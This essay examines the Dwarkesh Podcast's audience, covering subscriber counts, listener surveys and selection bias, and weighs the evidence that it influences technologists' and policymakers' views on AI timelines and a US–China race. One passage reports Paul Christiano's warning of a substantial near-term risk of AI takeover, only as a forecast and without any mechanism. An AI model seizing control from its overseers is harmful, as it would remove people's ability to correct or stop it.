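# The Dwarkesh Podcast: its audience, its reputation, and the evidence of its influence on technologists and policymakers

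## The show and what its influence could mean

The Dwarkesh Podcast is a long-form interview show about artificial intelligence, science and history. Its host, Dwarkesh Patel, started it in 2020 as a 19-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin. He called it The Lunar Society, after an eighteenth-century dinner club in Birmingham, England. The first episode, *Bryan Caplan* (2020), came out on 22 May and ran for an hour. Patel had emailed Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, without knowing him. "He assumed I had an actual podcast," Patel recalls in *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), a profile published by Mercury, a financial technology company. A New York Times profile, quoted at length in Caplan's *My Dwarkesh Story*, describes Patel recording in his dorm room, bored by online classes in the first months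 of the pandemic. Caplan helped him reach other economists, a few small grants kept the show going after he graduated, and he moved to San Francisco. He later renamed the show after himself, though another podcast, Infinite Loops (2023), still introduced him as the host of The Lunar Society in February 2023.

The guests are mostly AI researchers, heads of companies, historians and economists. They have included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sarah Paine, a historian at the US Naval War College who was previously little known outside her field. A conversation often lasts around two hours. Patel bills the show as "Deeply researched interviews", and he is known for that research. In a 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he said he spent about two weeks preparing for each guest, which allowed him one episode every other week. He told Mercury that before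 interviewing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he read most of that company's papers from the previous couple of years and talked to a dozen AI researchers. Before interviewing Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, he programmed a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. He dislikes stopping a guest to explain the basics, which he thinks listeners find patronising.

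### The claim

In April 2025 The Economist's *Money Talks* podcast interviewed Patel in the episode *Dwarkesh Patel*, whose full title calls him "the man who has the ear of Silicon Valley". It is hard to find a stronger short statement of the show's influence. Having someone's ear can mean only that they listen, but it usually means that they also give weight to what they hear and may act on it.

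The Economist's blurb supports the phrase by naming guests, including Zuckerberg and Nadella. But a guest may not be a listener. A chief executive may sit for two hours because the company wants to hire the engineers in the audience, and never play another episode. The phrase also doesn't cover government, though others have stretched it that way. Mercury had already counted "at least some of the right people in power" among the listeners.

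Put in full, then, the claim has four parts:

1. Technologists, investors and officials with unusual power listen to the show.
2. They take it seriously, as a source worth following and quoting.
3. It changes what they believe, above all about when advanced AI will arrive and about a race with China.
4. They act on the changed beliefs.

Someone could accept the first two and reject the rest without contradiction, since many people follow a show closely because they already agree with it.

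### The two beliefs

A timeline belief is a person's estimate of when AI will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. People state these estimates in ways that are hard to compare. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about the chance that AIs would surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Erdil also gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to happen by then. His two estimates are consistent, but they concern different events. Anyone who wants to show that a listener's timeline changed has to ask about the same event and the same date twice.

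The show and its host have offered different forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Patel's essay of June 2025 explained why he did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was right around the corner. In October 2025 the show ran an interview with the researcher Andrej Karpathy under a title that put AGI "still a decade away". By November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. Someone who followed the show over those eighteen months could have come to expect advanced AI later or sooner, depending on whose views they trusted most. The claim that the show shapes timelines is therefore too loose to test until someone specifies which episode had the effect and whether it made listeners' timelines longer or shorter.

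A race belief is the view that the United States and China are competing for a lead in advanced AI so large that the loser could not catch up. People who hold it may want to deny China chips, speed up American companies, or agree a treaty before anybody wins. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that if superintelligence will need a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. A politician's vote on export controls is therefore weak evidence of whether they hold the belief, and even weaker evidence of where they got it.

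AI researchers also believed in a race with China before many of the episodes that might have spread the belief. In the 2024 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel called a China race "so load-bearing" in those researchers' worldview, and doubted that they knew what was happening in China. He planned a trip there to find out. A researcher who listens to the show and believes in the race may well have believed in it before listening. Patel may even have picked up some of the belief from researchers, since he spends weeks talking to them before he records.

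### Five steps of influence

Advertising researchers have long divided persuasion into stages, because people can see an advertisement without buying the product. *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, a history of such models, includes one that David Schwartz proposed in 1969: exposure, attention, retention, attitude change, purchase. A similar scale works for a podcast, with citation added as a separate step because outsiders can see it. The listeners below are all invented.

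**Exposure** means that an episode reaches a person at all. If an engineer at a cloud computing company lets an interview autoplay while she cooks and turns it off after ten minutes, she may well add one to the view count. The count doesn't show whether she ever came back.

**Regular attention** means that a person follows the show and hears much of what it releases. For example, a venture capitalist might play every episode on his drive to work, love the ones about Rome and the Second World War, and think the AI guests are mostly promoting something. A survey would correctly count him as a regular listener, but that would not show that he repeats the AI guests' forecasts to anyone.

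**Citation** means that a person names or quotes an episode in an article, a paper, an investor letter or an official document. People can cite an episode without having heard it or changed their opinion because of it. For example, a policy analyst who already knows what her memo on chip exports will recommend might search for a supporting quotation and paste one in from a transcript.

**Change of belief** means that a person holds a different view because of an episode. For example, a congressional aide who thought human-level AI was forty years away might hear an argument in an interview that he can't answer, and change his estimate to fifteen years. If he works on farm subsidies, his new view won't change his boss's votes on AI or his own career.

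**Change of action** means that an episode causes a person to do something they would not otherwise have done. For example, the founder of a small software company hears a guest describe what AI agents will soon be able to do, decides that her product will be viable for only two more years, and drops it. If she would have dropped it anyway because she was running out of money, her decision would not be evidence of the podcast's influence.

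The steps run roughly from weak influence to strong, but people do not have to go through them in order. The aide changed his mind without citing anything. A minister might reach the fifth step without the first by acting on a briefing from an adviser who listens every week. The number of citations, whether small or large, therefore would not prove whether anyone changed their mind.

When people do move step by step from hearing an episode to acting on it, some drop out at each step. Suppose that 1,000 people hear an episode, a fifth of them become regular listeners, a tenth of those change a belief, and a tenth of those act on it. That leaves 200 regular listeners, 20 who change a belief, and 2 who act. If both of those people run frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, their actions could matter more than everything else the show ever does. Audience size, whether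 large or small, is therefore weak evidence of the show's influence.

### The counterfactual problem

Even a belief that changed right after an episode may not have changed because of it. The episode's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had Patel never published it (the counterfactual), and only the first can be observed. Caplan cannot check his own influence on the show's beginnings for the same reason. He writes that Patel "probably would have done just as well without me", though he allows that he may conceivably have made the difference.

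The influence of most of the show's AI episodes is hard to isolate because the guests also speak elsewhere. Paul Christiano, for example, once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. On Monday 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a three-night series in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported the warning on the 12th, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) covered the lectures for Forbes Australia on the 14th. His 99-minute podcast episode, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), came out on the 16th. In it he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and said that China could steal it from laboratories with weak security. A day later, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk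 next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) covered the episode for The Next Web and also mentioned the lectures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the interview at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), noting that Christiano had given three lectures "to tell us this" and had also gone on the podcast.

An investor who became more pessimistic about AI that week could have been influenced by the lectures, either report of them, the episode, the article about the episode, or a friend who had come across any of these. She could also have been reacting to the same events that were worrying Christiano, who pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. In an invented example, her estimate of the chance of superintelligence within a year rises from 10% to 25%, while the estimates of similar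 investors who missed the episode rise from 10% to 22%. Comparing her increase with theirs puts the podcast's effect at three percentage points, which is a better estimate than the fifteen points found by comparing only her own views before and after the episode.

Even the three would depend on the other investors being similar, and people who choose a two-hour interview about AI differ from people who don't. Researchers who studied television commercials in the 1972 US presidential campaign had a similar problem when they compared heavy viewers with light ones, because something other than the commercials could have changed the heavy viewers' minds. An experiment could avoid this problem by sending the episode to a randomly chosen half of a group of congressional aides and asking all of them for their timelines a month later.

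Like Christiano, other guests have also discussed their ideas elsewhere. Patel's April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, spent more than half an hour on whether to sell AI chips to China. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, also from 2026, covers China too, and its *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, from 2025, covers export limits. Kokotajlo described a plan he hoped policymakers would adopt on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, three months before his debate with Erdil.

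The show can still have an effect. An interview can get an idea to people sooner, or to people who would never sit through a lecture. It can also draw out something the guest had not planned to say. When Patel asked Christiano where he would place the risk, he answered "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" of a takeover within a year, and The Next Web based its headline on that answer. A distinctive number like this helps in tracing influence, because people who repeat it probably got it from the episode, directly or indirectly. They might, however, have worried just as much without it. Influence is also easier to trace for guests with few other outlets, so an episode with a little-known historian may have a clearer effect than one with a famous chief executive.

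### Kinds of evidence

The evidence comes in several kinds, and they reach different distances along the scale.

| Kind of evidence | Furthest step it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of subscribers, views and downloads | Exposure | One person can account for many views, and the totals leave out who the listeners are |
| Surveys of listeners or of an industry | Regular attention | Selection bias: the people who answer may differ from the people the survey is meant to describe |
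| Money from backers and sponsors | Regular attention, indirectly | A sponsor pays for access to an audience, whatever that audience believes |
| Testimony from named listeners | Change of belief or action, if they say what changed and why | Praise is cheap, and few people know exactly what changed their mind |
| Citation traces: searches for documents that name or quote an episode | Citation | Writers quote what they already agree with, and often leave out what persuaded them |
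| Forecasts or opinions from before and after an episode | Change of belief | Other news arrives in the same weeks |
| Records of decisions, such as laws, investments and resignations | Change of action | Few people write down their real reasons |

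## Audience size and growth: platform counts and outside estimates

The earliest audience figures come from Patel's memory. In a 2024 update on the podcast's site, he wrote that he had a "few hundred listeners" around the time he graduated, when the first grant came. In a 2025 Q&A episode, he recalled having 1,000 followers for three years, and said he didn't think those years had helped much except by giving him time to improve.

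The audience grew quickly in the spring of 2024. In a YouTube post advertising for an editor, with a deadline of 9 June, Patel wrote that the channel had "almost 4x-ed in the last 2 months", but didn't specify whether he meant views or subscribers. On 13 June he published a page for potential sponsors, preserved in a collection of bookmarks called *Podcasting*, which gave an average of 569,983 viewers and listeners over the last five episodes. In the progress update that summer he wrote more loosely of "hundreds of thousands of people". The sponsor page online in August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sponsor the podcast*, gives no audience figure per episode and describes engagement only as "high, and growing fast".

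The YouTube subscriber count is the best evidence of later growth. LunarCrush's *@dwarkeshpatel Dwarkesh Patel*, a page from a social media analytics company, listed 1.2 million subscribers in February 2026, up 95% in a year, which implies about 600,000 in February 2025. CreatorDB's *Dwarkeshpatel* (2026), a profile in a database that advertisers use to find video makers, listed 1.4 million on 4 September 2026.

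| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Around Patel's graduation | A few hundred | Listeners, from memory |
| June 2024 | 569,983 | Average viewers plus listeners over five episodes |
| Mid-2024 | "Hundreds of thousands" | People who get value from the show, in Patel's words |
| February 2025 | About 600,000 | YouTube subscribers, worked out from LunarCrush's growth rate |
| February 2026 | 1.2 million | YouTube subscribers |
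| September 2026 | 1.4 million | YouTube subscribers |

The channel is still growing, but more slowly. It gained nearly 50,000 subscribers a month in the year to February 2026. CreatorDB shows a gain of 74,000 over the 90 days to early September, or about 25,000 a month. (CreatorDB also gives 74,000 as the gain over the whole year, which must be an error, since the channel gained far more than that between February and September alone.)

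### What each number counts

Subscribing to a YouTube channel is free, and some subscribers may have stopped watching years ago. YouTube also rounds the public subscriber count to three significant figures, according to Podnews' *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026), a press release about a much larger show. For a channel of Patel's size, the public count therefore changes in steps of 10,000, so the gain of 20,000 that CreatorDB reports for the latest 30 days is only two steps.

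YouTube's view totals count plays. Since March 2025, it has counted a view of a Short, its vertical clip format, every time the clip starts or loops, so someone who scrolls past a clip adds as much to the total as someone who finishes a two-hour interview.

A download is an app's request for an audio file. Many podcast hosting services follow the guidelines of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, and count a download once the app has fetched at least a minute of audio. Apps often fetch new episodes automatically, so a download doesn't prove that anyone played the episode. Followers on Spotify and Apple Podcasts are much like subscribers on YouTube.

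A podcast's chart rank is its position relative to other shows in one category, in one country, on one day, and does not measure the size of its audience. Apple bases its charts on listening, new follows and how many people finish episodes, so a show can climb because it gained listeners or because its competitors released nothing that week.

Adding these numbers together would count some people more than once. For example, someone who subscribes on YouTube and follows the show on Spotify would add two to the total of subscribers and followers. If she started an interview on one app and finished it on the other, she would also add two to the total of views and listens. Patel's figure of 569,983 has the same problem because it adds viewers to listeners. The number of different people who played an average episode must have been lower, though probably not by half, since most people stick to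 one app.

Play counts also don't measure how much of an episode people hear. Patel told sponsors that 62.5% of people who listened to at least the first 45 seconds of an episode finished it. That is a high rate for a show this long, but it comes from Apple Podcasts, where people have usually chosen an episode on purpose, and it excludes anyone who stopped within the first 45 seconds.

### Outside estimates and chart ranks

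Several companies sell estimates of podcast audiences, and their figures for this show are poor. In June 2026 CastFox, a tracking site, gave Patel between 682,000 and 2.2 million listeners per episode. CastFox infers its figures from chart positions in 49 countries, and the country figures suggest that the method doesn't work. It estimated a monthly audience of 300,000 to 1 million in the United States, and exactly the same in Australia, which has about a twelfth as many people. It also estimated that the show had between 909,000 and 3 million active followers, though it had tracked only 5,700 real ones. The low end of the per-episode range is fairly close to Patel's own average from 2024, but given the method, that could easily be luck.

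A month later Choppity, a video editing company that publishes podcast rankings, put Patel's YouTube subscribers at 450,000, about a third of the true number. The channel had passed 450,000 before February 2025, so Choppity may have copied an old count. Choppity doesn't explain its estimates of 350,000 followers on Spotify and 280,000 on Apple, and there is little reason to trust them more than the YouTube figure.

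The sites differ even on the number of episodes. Around June 2026, CastFox listed 123, the podcast database Rephonic listed 126, and My Podcast Data listed 128. Rephonic keeps its listener estimates behind a paywall but shows an average rating of 4.7 stars from about 2,600 ratings.

Counts from a single app are more reliable but cover only a small part of the audience. In March 2026, Castbox showed 3,596 subscribers for Patel's show and 83,942 plays across 120 episodes, or about 700 plays per episode. Those plays are probably real, but few people use Castbox, and nobody can estimate the show's total audience from them without knowing what share of its listeners use the app.

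The chart ranks are at least direct observations. On 15 June 2026, My Podcast Data listed the show 19th on Apple's technology chart in the United States and 10th in Britain, and 7th and 6th on Spotify's. Ranks can move quickly, and in Germany the show rose from 34th to 25th on Apple in a single day. The American and British ranks put it among the leading technology podcasts in those countries, but a show ranked 19th in technology can be far down the chart for all podcasts.

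### History and AI

Famous guests don't necessarily draw larger audiences, according to the analytics Patel described in the 2024 update. His most popular guest was Sarah Paine, the military historian. He expected an interview with two AI researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, to be too technical for most people, but it went viral and did better than the two episodes before it, both with famous chief executives.

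LunarCrush's figures from February 2026 agree about Paine. They count "engagements", which the page doesn't define. The numbers are too large to be likes and comments alone, so they presumably include views, but they are only a substitute for view counts. The only interview for which Patel gave sponsors a view count was Paine's first, from October 2023, which had passed a million views on YouTube by June 2024.

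| Full episode | Released | Engagements by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Paine on the war for India | January 2025 | 4.9 million |
| Sarah Paine on why dictators repeat a fatal mistake | October 2023 | 4.6 million |
| Sarah Paine on Mao | January 2025 | 2.2 million |
| David Reich on ancient DNA | August 2024 | 1.9 million |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 1.2 million |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | 1.2 million |
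| Mark Zuckerberg, first interview | April 2024 | 876,000 |
| Elon Musk | February 2026 | 823,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 364,000 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, second interview | April 2025 | 359,000 |
| Satya Nadella | November 2025 | 312,000 |
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, second interview | May 2025 | 191,000 |

Douglas and Bricken's second interview doesn't seem to have repeated the success of their first, at least on YouTube, where it had about half the engagements of Zuckerberg's interview from the month before.

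LunarCrush's list of top posts allows a rough estimate of how much of the YouTube audience goes to AI. The list includes 25 full interviews and lectures with readable engagement figures. Fifteen are about AI or the chips it runs on, and ten are about history or human origins. The AI group drew about 7.4 million of the 28.8 million engagements, or 26%. The median was about 355,000 engagements for the AI group and 1.6 million for the history group.

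AI's share of views for the show as a whole could be well off from 26%. The list leaves out most of the episodes, and if those are mainly about AI, the share would be higher. The Musk and Amodei interviews had been out for only days, while some of Paine's lectures had been out for a year. The figures also exclude people who listen on Apple or Spotify, where AI episodes might do better. Still, only a large correction would make AI the main thing people watch on the channel.

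Clips shift the totals much further toward subjects other than AI. A Paine clip about China's Great Leap Forward had 22.6 million engagements, three times as many as all fifteen AI interviews combined. A clip of Reich on genetics and the Indian caste system had 19.9 million. A clip of Sutskever explaining why "vibe coding" fails reached 1.2 million, but most of the other AI clips on the list had well under 200,000. CreatorDB counts 5.8 uploads a week, or about 25 a month, but the show released only about three full episodes a month in the spring of 2026, so most of the channel's uploads are clips.

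This matters because the clips bring in subscribers. In the 2025 question-and-answer episode, Patel said YouTube Shorts were the most successful thing he had done for growth, responsible for "at least half the growth of the podcast or something". He never managed the same on TikTok. If half of the new subscribers came through Shorts, and the most popular Shorts are about Mao, Putin and the Second World War, then several hundred thousand of the 1.4 million may have subscribed without any interest in AI. Some of them will have gone on to watch Karpathy or Sutskever. Nobody outside the channel can tell how many, though Patel could probably find out from his analytics.

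The older figure of 569,983 is less affected by this problem, because the interviews leading up to June 2024, with Douglas and Bricken, Zuckerberg, the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman and Aschenbrenner, all dealt with AI. It is a better guide to an AI episode's audience than the subscriber count, even though it is more than two years old. A fair guess is that an AI interview today gets several hundred thousand plays across all platforms, and that a few get well over a million.

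Several of Paine's history lectures and clips are about Chinese strategy, and one clip on how invading Taiwan would end China had 4.8 million engagements. The clip could shape viewers' opinions of China, and so what they think about an AI race, even if they never watch an interview about AI. But only the AI episodes are likely to have much effect on their beliefs about AI timelines.

### Compared with other shows

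The show is mid-sized by general standards. *The Diary of a CEO*, a British interview show about business, health and other topics, had 21.3 million YouTube subscribers on 1 November 2026, about fifteen times as many as Patel. It gained roughly 7 million in ten months. The measurement company Podscribe estimated that it averaged 4.4 million downloads and views per episode in July 2026, according to a press release carried by Podnews. That is nearly eight times Patel's average from 2024. Lex Fridman, who also interviews AI researchers and heads of technology companies at length, has close to five million subscribers, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

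Patel's audience is less unusual among technical shows. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers that added a podcast in 2024, promises sponsors 500,000 to 650,000 views per episode across video and audio in the first 30 days. Patel's average of 569,983 falls in the middle of that range, though both figures come from people selling advertisements. His average had no 30-day limit (the Zuckerberg interview had been out for eight weeks when he published the average), so his 30-day figure may have been slightly lower than The Pragmatic Engineer's in 2024. His audience has probably grown since.

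Since the show's size is unexceptional, the case for its influence has to rest on who is in the audience.

### Weighting viewers by importance

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to put a number on that for a group of YouTube channels in Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). They wanted to know which channels about AI safety did the most good per dollar, in the way that GiveWell compares charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

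Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms estimate how long people spent watching. Abramovitch took views and lengths from YouTube and, where creators hadn't sent him their own data, assumed that people watch 33% of a video. The other three are weights:

- **Qa** is the quality of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and most values fall between 0.1 and 100, but an audience made up only of the US president might get a billion.
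- **Qf** is how well a video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber.
- **Qm** is how far the message fits the values of whoever does the scoring. It runs from 1 for exactly the right message to −1 for its opposite.

Dividing the result by the cost of the videos gave about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar for good channels.

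Patel's show isn't in the ranking. Chen wanted to include it because it reaches important people, but Abramovitch thought very few of its videos counted as AI safety. He asked around 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them named Miles first, and none named Patel. That is reasonable evidence that people don't think of Patel as an AI safety YouTuber, but weak evidence about whether officials and lab leaders watch him.

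The ranking drew objections in the comments. One video maker, Michael, reported that his most viewed podcasts averaged 12% watch time, and argued that 33% was about three times too high for podcasts. He also objected to his YouTube channel's overall quality weight of 0.2, calculating 2.7 from the same three factors. Abramovitch accepted that the data had mistakes, defended his weights, and encouraged readers to enter their own.

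The same freedom would make a score for Patel nearly meaningless. If a two-hour AI interview gets 500,000 views and people watch a third of it, the total is about 20 million viewer minutes. With Qf and Qm at 0.5 each, the score would be about 5 million for an audience of average importance. It would rise to about 60 million with the audience weight of 12 that Abramovitch gave Miles, and to about 500 million with a weight of 100, which is still within the normal range. Somebody who already believes that influential people in Silicon Valley listen to Patel would choose a high weight, which would produce a high score.

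## Who listens: audience and industry surveys

Patel has published one set of figures on what his listeners do for a living. In June 2024 he announced a questionnaire on Twitter (now X), and about 660 people filled it in. He put the results on a page for potential sponsors, and the copy in *Podcasting* is the fullest.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Engineer | 40.8% |
| Researcher | 24.3% |
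| Product manager, or in operations and strategy | 14.6% |
| Chief executive | 14.5% |
| Other top executive or vice president | 7.8% |
| Works in AI | 45.1% |
| Plans to work in AI | 18.8% |
| Runs a startup they founded | 18.9% |
| Controls a yearly budget of $1 million to $10 million | 12.1% |
| Controls a yearly budget above $10 million | 6.1% |
| Has had a company buy something worth over $100,000 | 23.7% |

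People could tick more than one occupation. The five occupations in the table add up to 102%, so at least a few did.

If these shares held for everyone who plays an episode, one listener in seven would be a chief executive, and almost two in three would work in AI or plan to.

### The questions

The form that the Dwarkesh Podcast (2024) posted did not ask how big a respondent's company was, so the head of Microsoft and someone running a new one-person company could both tick "CEO".

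The budget answers give some idea of how many of the chief executives run large organisations. Of the 660 people, about 96 (14.5%) were chief executives and about 40 (6.1%) had budgets above $10 million. At least 56 or so of the chief executives therefore had smaller budgets or skipped the question. The number was probably higher, because some of the 40 were probably vice presidents or research directors.

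The reported budgets may be inflated, because the form invited founders to give their "total cash on hand" instead of an annual budget. If a startup had just raised $1.5 million and spent $500,000 a year, its founder would count among the 18.2% who control more than $1 million a year. About 120 respondents reported more than $1 million, and about 125 were running a startup they had founded, so founders who gave their cash on hand could account for a good part of the 18.2%.

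Patel also described some answers to sponsors in stronger terms than he had used in the questions. He asked respondents for the most expensive item they had "helped" their organisation acquire, then wrote on the sponsor page that they had "made their companies acquire" it. An engineer who compared cloud providers before the finance director signed the contract would have helped with the purchase without making the company buy anything. Similarly, Patel described 23.6% of respondents as currently working at a startup, though the option they chose also covered people who had worked at one in the past.

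The "working in AI" category was also broad. It covered products, startups, research and academia, so it could include both a web developer adding a chatbot to a shop's website and a researcher at a frontier lab.

According to the form, Patel needed the answers "to show potential sponsors". It had no fields for a name or an employer. Fans who wanted to help could have exaggerated their answers without anyone being able to check, though there is no particular reason to think that many did.

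### Sampling error and selection bias

Even if Patel had picked his 660 people at random from the whole audience, the share of chief executives among them would differ a little from the true share by chance. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. With p = 0.145 and n = 660, the margin is 2.7 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 11.8% and 17.2%.

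But he didn't pick them at random. As he warned sponsors, people found out about the survey "via my Twitter", so respondents had to see his post and care enough about the show to fill in a form. The survey therefore probably over-represents startup founders and AI researchers, who spend a lot of time on Twitter, and under-represents people who watch Sarah Paine's lectures on television, who may never have had an account.

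This is selection bias, and it can be much larger than the sampling error. If chief executives make up a share p of the audience and are r times as likely as other listeners to answer, then:

Share of chief executives in the survey = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

With p = 3% and r = 5.5, the formula gives 0.165 / 1.135, or 14.5%. The survey would have produced the same headline number even though only three listeners in a hundred were chief executives. Other combinations give the same result:

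| True share of chief executives | How likely they were to answer, compared with other listeners |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17 times |
| 3% | 5.5 times |
| 5% | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 1.5 times |
| 14.5% | Equally |
| 25% | Half |

The last row is possible in principle, since busy people skip forms. The 3% row is plausible because so few people answered. Patel's average audience that month was 569,983, so roughly one person in 860 responded. In the 3% case, about one in 180 chief executives answered, compared with about one in 980 of the rest of the audience. Both fractions are tiny, and a difference in Twitter habits could easily explain the gap between them.

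The same arithmetic applies to the share of listeners who work in AI. If the true share were a fifth, and those people were 3.3 times as likely as other listeners to answer the survey, it would show roughly the 45.1% that Patel reported.

A survey of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to look for ways to do the most good and has steered many people into AI safety, shows how much recruitment can affect a survey's results. In 2024, 8.4% of respondents said they had first heard of the movement through the blog Astral Codex Ten, which had also advertised the survey. The figure fell to 4.6% when the researchers excluded everyone who had reached the survey through the blog. The true share may lie between the two, because this also excluded some genuine readers. Only about one respondent in seven had come to the survey through the blog, whereas Patel advertised his survey through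 his own Twitter account.

The 14.5% figure is therefore probably too high, perhaps several times too high. Patel could refine it using the form's existing answers about whether people used YouTube, Spotify, Apple Podcasts or transcripts. He could calculate the share of chief executives on each platform and weight it by that platform's real audience. That would reduce the bias toward one platform's users, but not the bias toward people who follow him on Twitter.

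### Scaling up to the whole audience

Multiplying the survey's percentages by the size of the audience doesn't give believable counts of the show's listeners, because the percentages have selection bias and the audience figure counts some people twice. The calculation gives about 82,600 chief executives per episode. It also gives 257,000 people working in AI, many times the combined staff of the frontier labs in 2024, and almost 35,000 people who each control more than $10 million a year, or at least $348 billion between them.

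The survey is much better evidence that the show had some well-placed listeners. If respondents told the truth, about 300 people who worked in AI, and 40 who controlled more than $10 million, followed the show closely enough to fill in a form about it. This holds regardless of how Patel recruited them. A few hundred such listeners could be enough to support a claim about influence, and the survey makes it quite likely that the show had them.

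Patel's survey describes only the audience of 2024. He ran it after a series of AI interviews, when people in AI may have made up an unusually large part of the audience, and many of the YouTube subscribers who joined later probably came for history clips. The number of powerful listeners may have risen since then even if their share has fallen. A second survey would help to settle this, but Patel hasn't published one.

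### Leaders in government

Patel has changed his description of the audience, but it still rests on the same survey. In June 2024 he offered sponsors "an unmatched density of the most important decision makers in business and technology". On the podcast's web page as it stood in November 2025, he called the audience "probably the smartest and most valuable" in the world for a show of its size, and didn't mention officials among the listeners. By August 2026 he had put a new heading above the survey results, "Contains top leaders in technology, AI, and government".

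The percentages under that heading cover chief executives, other executives, engineers and researchers. None covers government. (The 2026 page also gives the share of other top executives as 9% in one place and 7.8% in another, which looks like a slip.)

Patel probably knows what share of respondents work in policy or government, because the questionnaire listed "Policy & Government" as an occupation. None of the three versions of the page gives that figure. They also omit students and investors, so he may have chosen the groups that matter most to companies selling software. But a large government share would have been a good selling point, so the omission is mild evidence that the share was small.

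Even if the figure were published, we could learn little from it about top leaders. If 2% had ticked the box, that would be 13 people, and they could be city planners or analysts at think tanks. A figure of zero wouldn't rule out powerful listeners either. If five US senators had played every episode in the spring of 2024, a random sample of 660 from an audience of 570,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

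The survey Patel printed beneath the heading doesn't support the word "government", so citing it for that claim would be a mistake. The heading may still be true, since Patel talks to many people and may know of officials who listen.

### Other shows' claims

Podcasts often advertise an elite audience, and they have an incentive to do so because sponsors pay more to reach people with money or authority. Farnam Street's *Inquire about Sponsorship* calls the audience of The Knowledge Project, a business podcast, "highly affluent". The Pragmatic Engineer advertises that 25% of its audience are engineering leaders, from engineering managers to chief technology officers, and that 60% are software engineers. Latent Space, a podcast for engineers who build with AI, says it has "informally heard" that Satya Nadella listens.

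The closest match to Patel's page is the Joe Walker Podcast's *Sponsor Kit*. Walker interviews economists, scientists and politicians in Australia, and claims "a uniquely influential audience" that includes the civil servants who run government departments. Of the 228 people who answered his survey in late 2024, 24.1% were responsible for yearly budgets above $1 million, compared with 18.2% of Patel's respondents. With samples this small, chance alone could produce a six-point gap, so the two groups may well have been equally senior by that measure.

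Walker's show averages about 35,000 listens and views per episode, around a sixteenth of Patel's average in 2024. The shows also differ in country and subject, yet about a fifth of respondents to each survey reported budgets of over $1 million. Both audiences may really be that senior, but it seems at least as likely that a survey of the keenest fans of almost any serious interview show would find something similar. If so, Patel's figures don't set his audience apart very much.

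Walker offers more evidence than Patel does for the government audience he boasts about. He reports that 13.8% of his survey's respondents work in government, and he quotes praise from Andrew Charlton, the cabinet secretary who leads the Australian government's AI strategy. The survey has the usual problems, and Walker doesn't explain how he found his respondents.

A bigger sample doesn't solve the problem. Ferriss, an American author and podcast host, got nearly 8,000 replies to a survey of his newsletter's subscribers (Ferriss 2024). About 45% had a master's degree or higher, and nearly half had a household income of at least $150,000. The sampling error is only about one percentage point, but the survey leaves out casual listeners. People who subscribe to a podcaster's newsletter and then answer his survey are unusually devoted, which may partly explain why 77% had bought something he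 recommended.

Patel discloses more about his survey than some other hosts do about theirs. He published its date, sample size and main weakness, whereas The Pragmatic Engineer's sponsor page gives percentages without a sample size.

### AI engineers

An independent survey avoids the problem of a host choosing the respondents or presenting the results. The venture capital firm Amplify Partners runs one every year among people who build products with AI. For *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), 500 respondents selected all the podcasts and newsletters they actively learned from at least once a month.

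That question is a good measure of regular attention because it sets a higher bar than asking whether people have heard of a show, and it gives a time period. Latent Space came first among both podcasts and newsletters. The report's text names no other podcast, so Patel's rank can't be determined from it.

The survey was only partly independent, however. Amplify ran it with Latent Space, and Yaron acknowledged "a bit of bias" in the ranking for that reason. At the AI Engineer World's Fair, Yaron thanked Latent Space's co-host, swyx, as one of the organisers, then said that many of the 500 respondents were in the audience or watching the livestream. Latent Space has also urged its listeners to take the AI Engineering survey, offering more than $2,000 in credits and free conference tickets.

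The formula for chief executives applies here too. If a fifth of all AI engineers learned from Latent Space every month, and they were four times as likely as the rest to take the survey, half of the respondents would name it. This survey would probably have ranked Latent Space first even if another podcast were more popular among AI engineers, though Latent Space may still be the most popular.

The effect on Patel's show is harder to predict. Engineers who follow one technical AI podcast probably follow others, which would raise his share, but a survey with more respondents from his own audience would have raised it further. A rank is also less useful than a percentage, since the third most popular podcast in a list could reach 40% of respondents or 4%.

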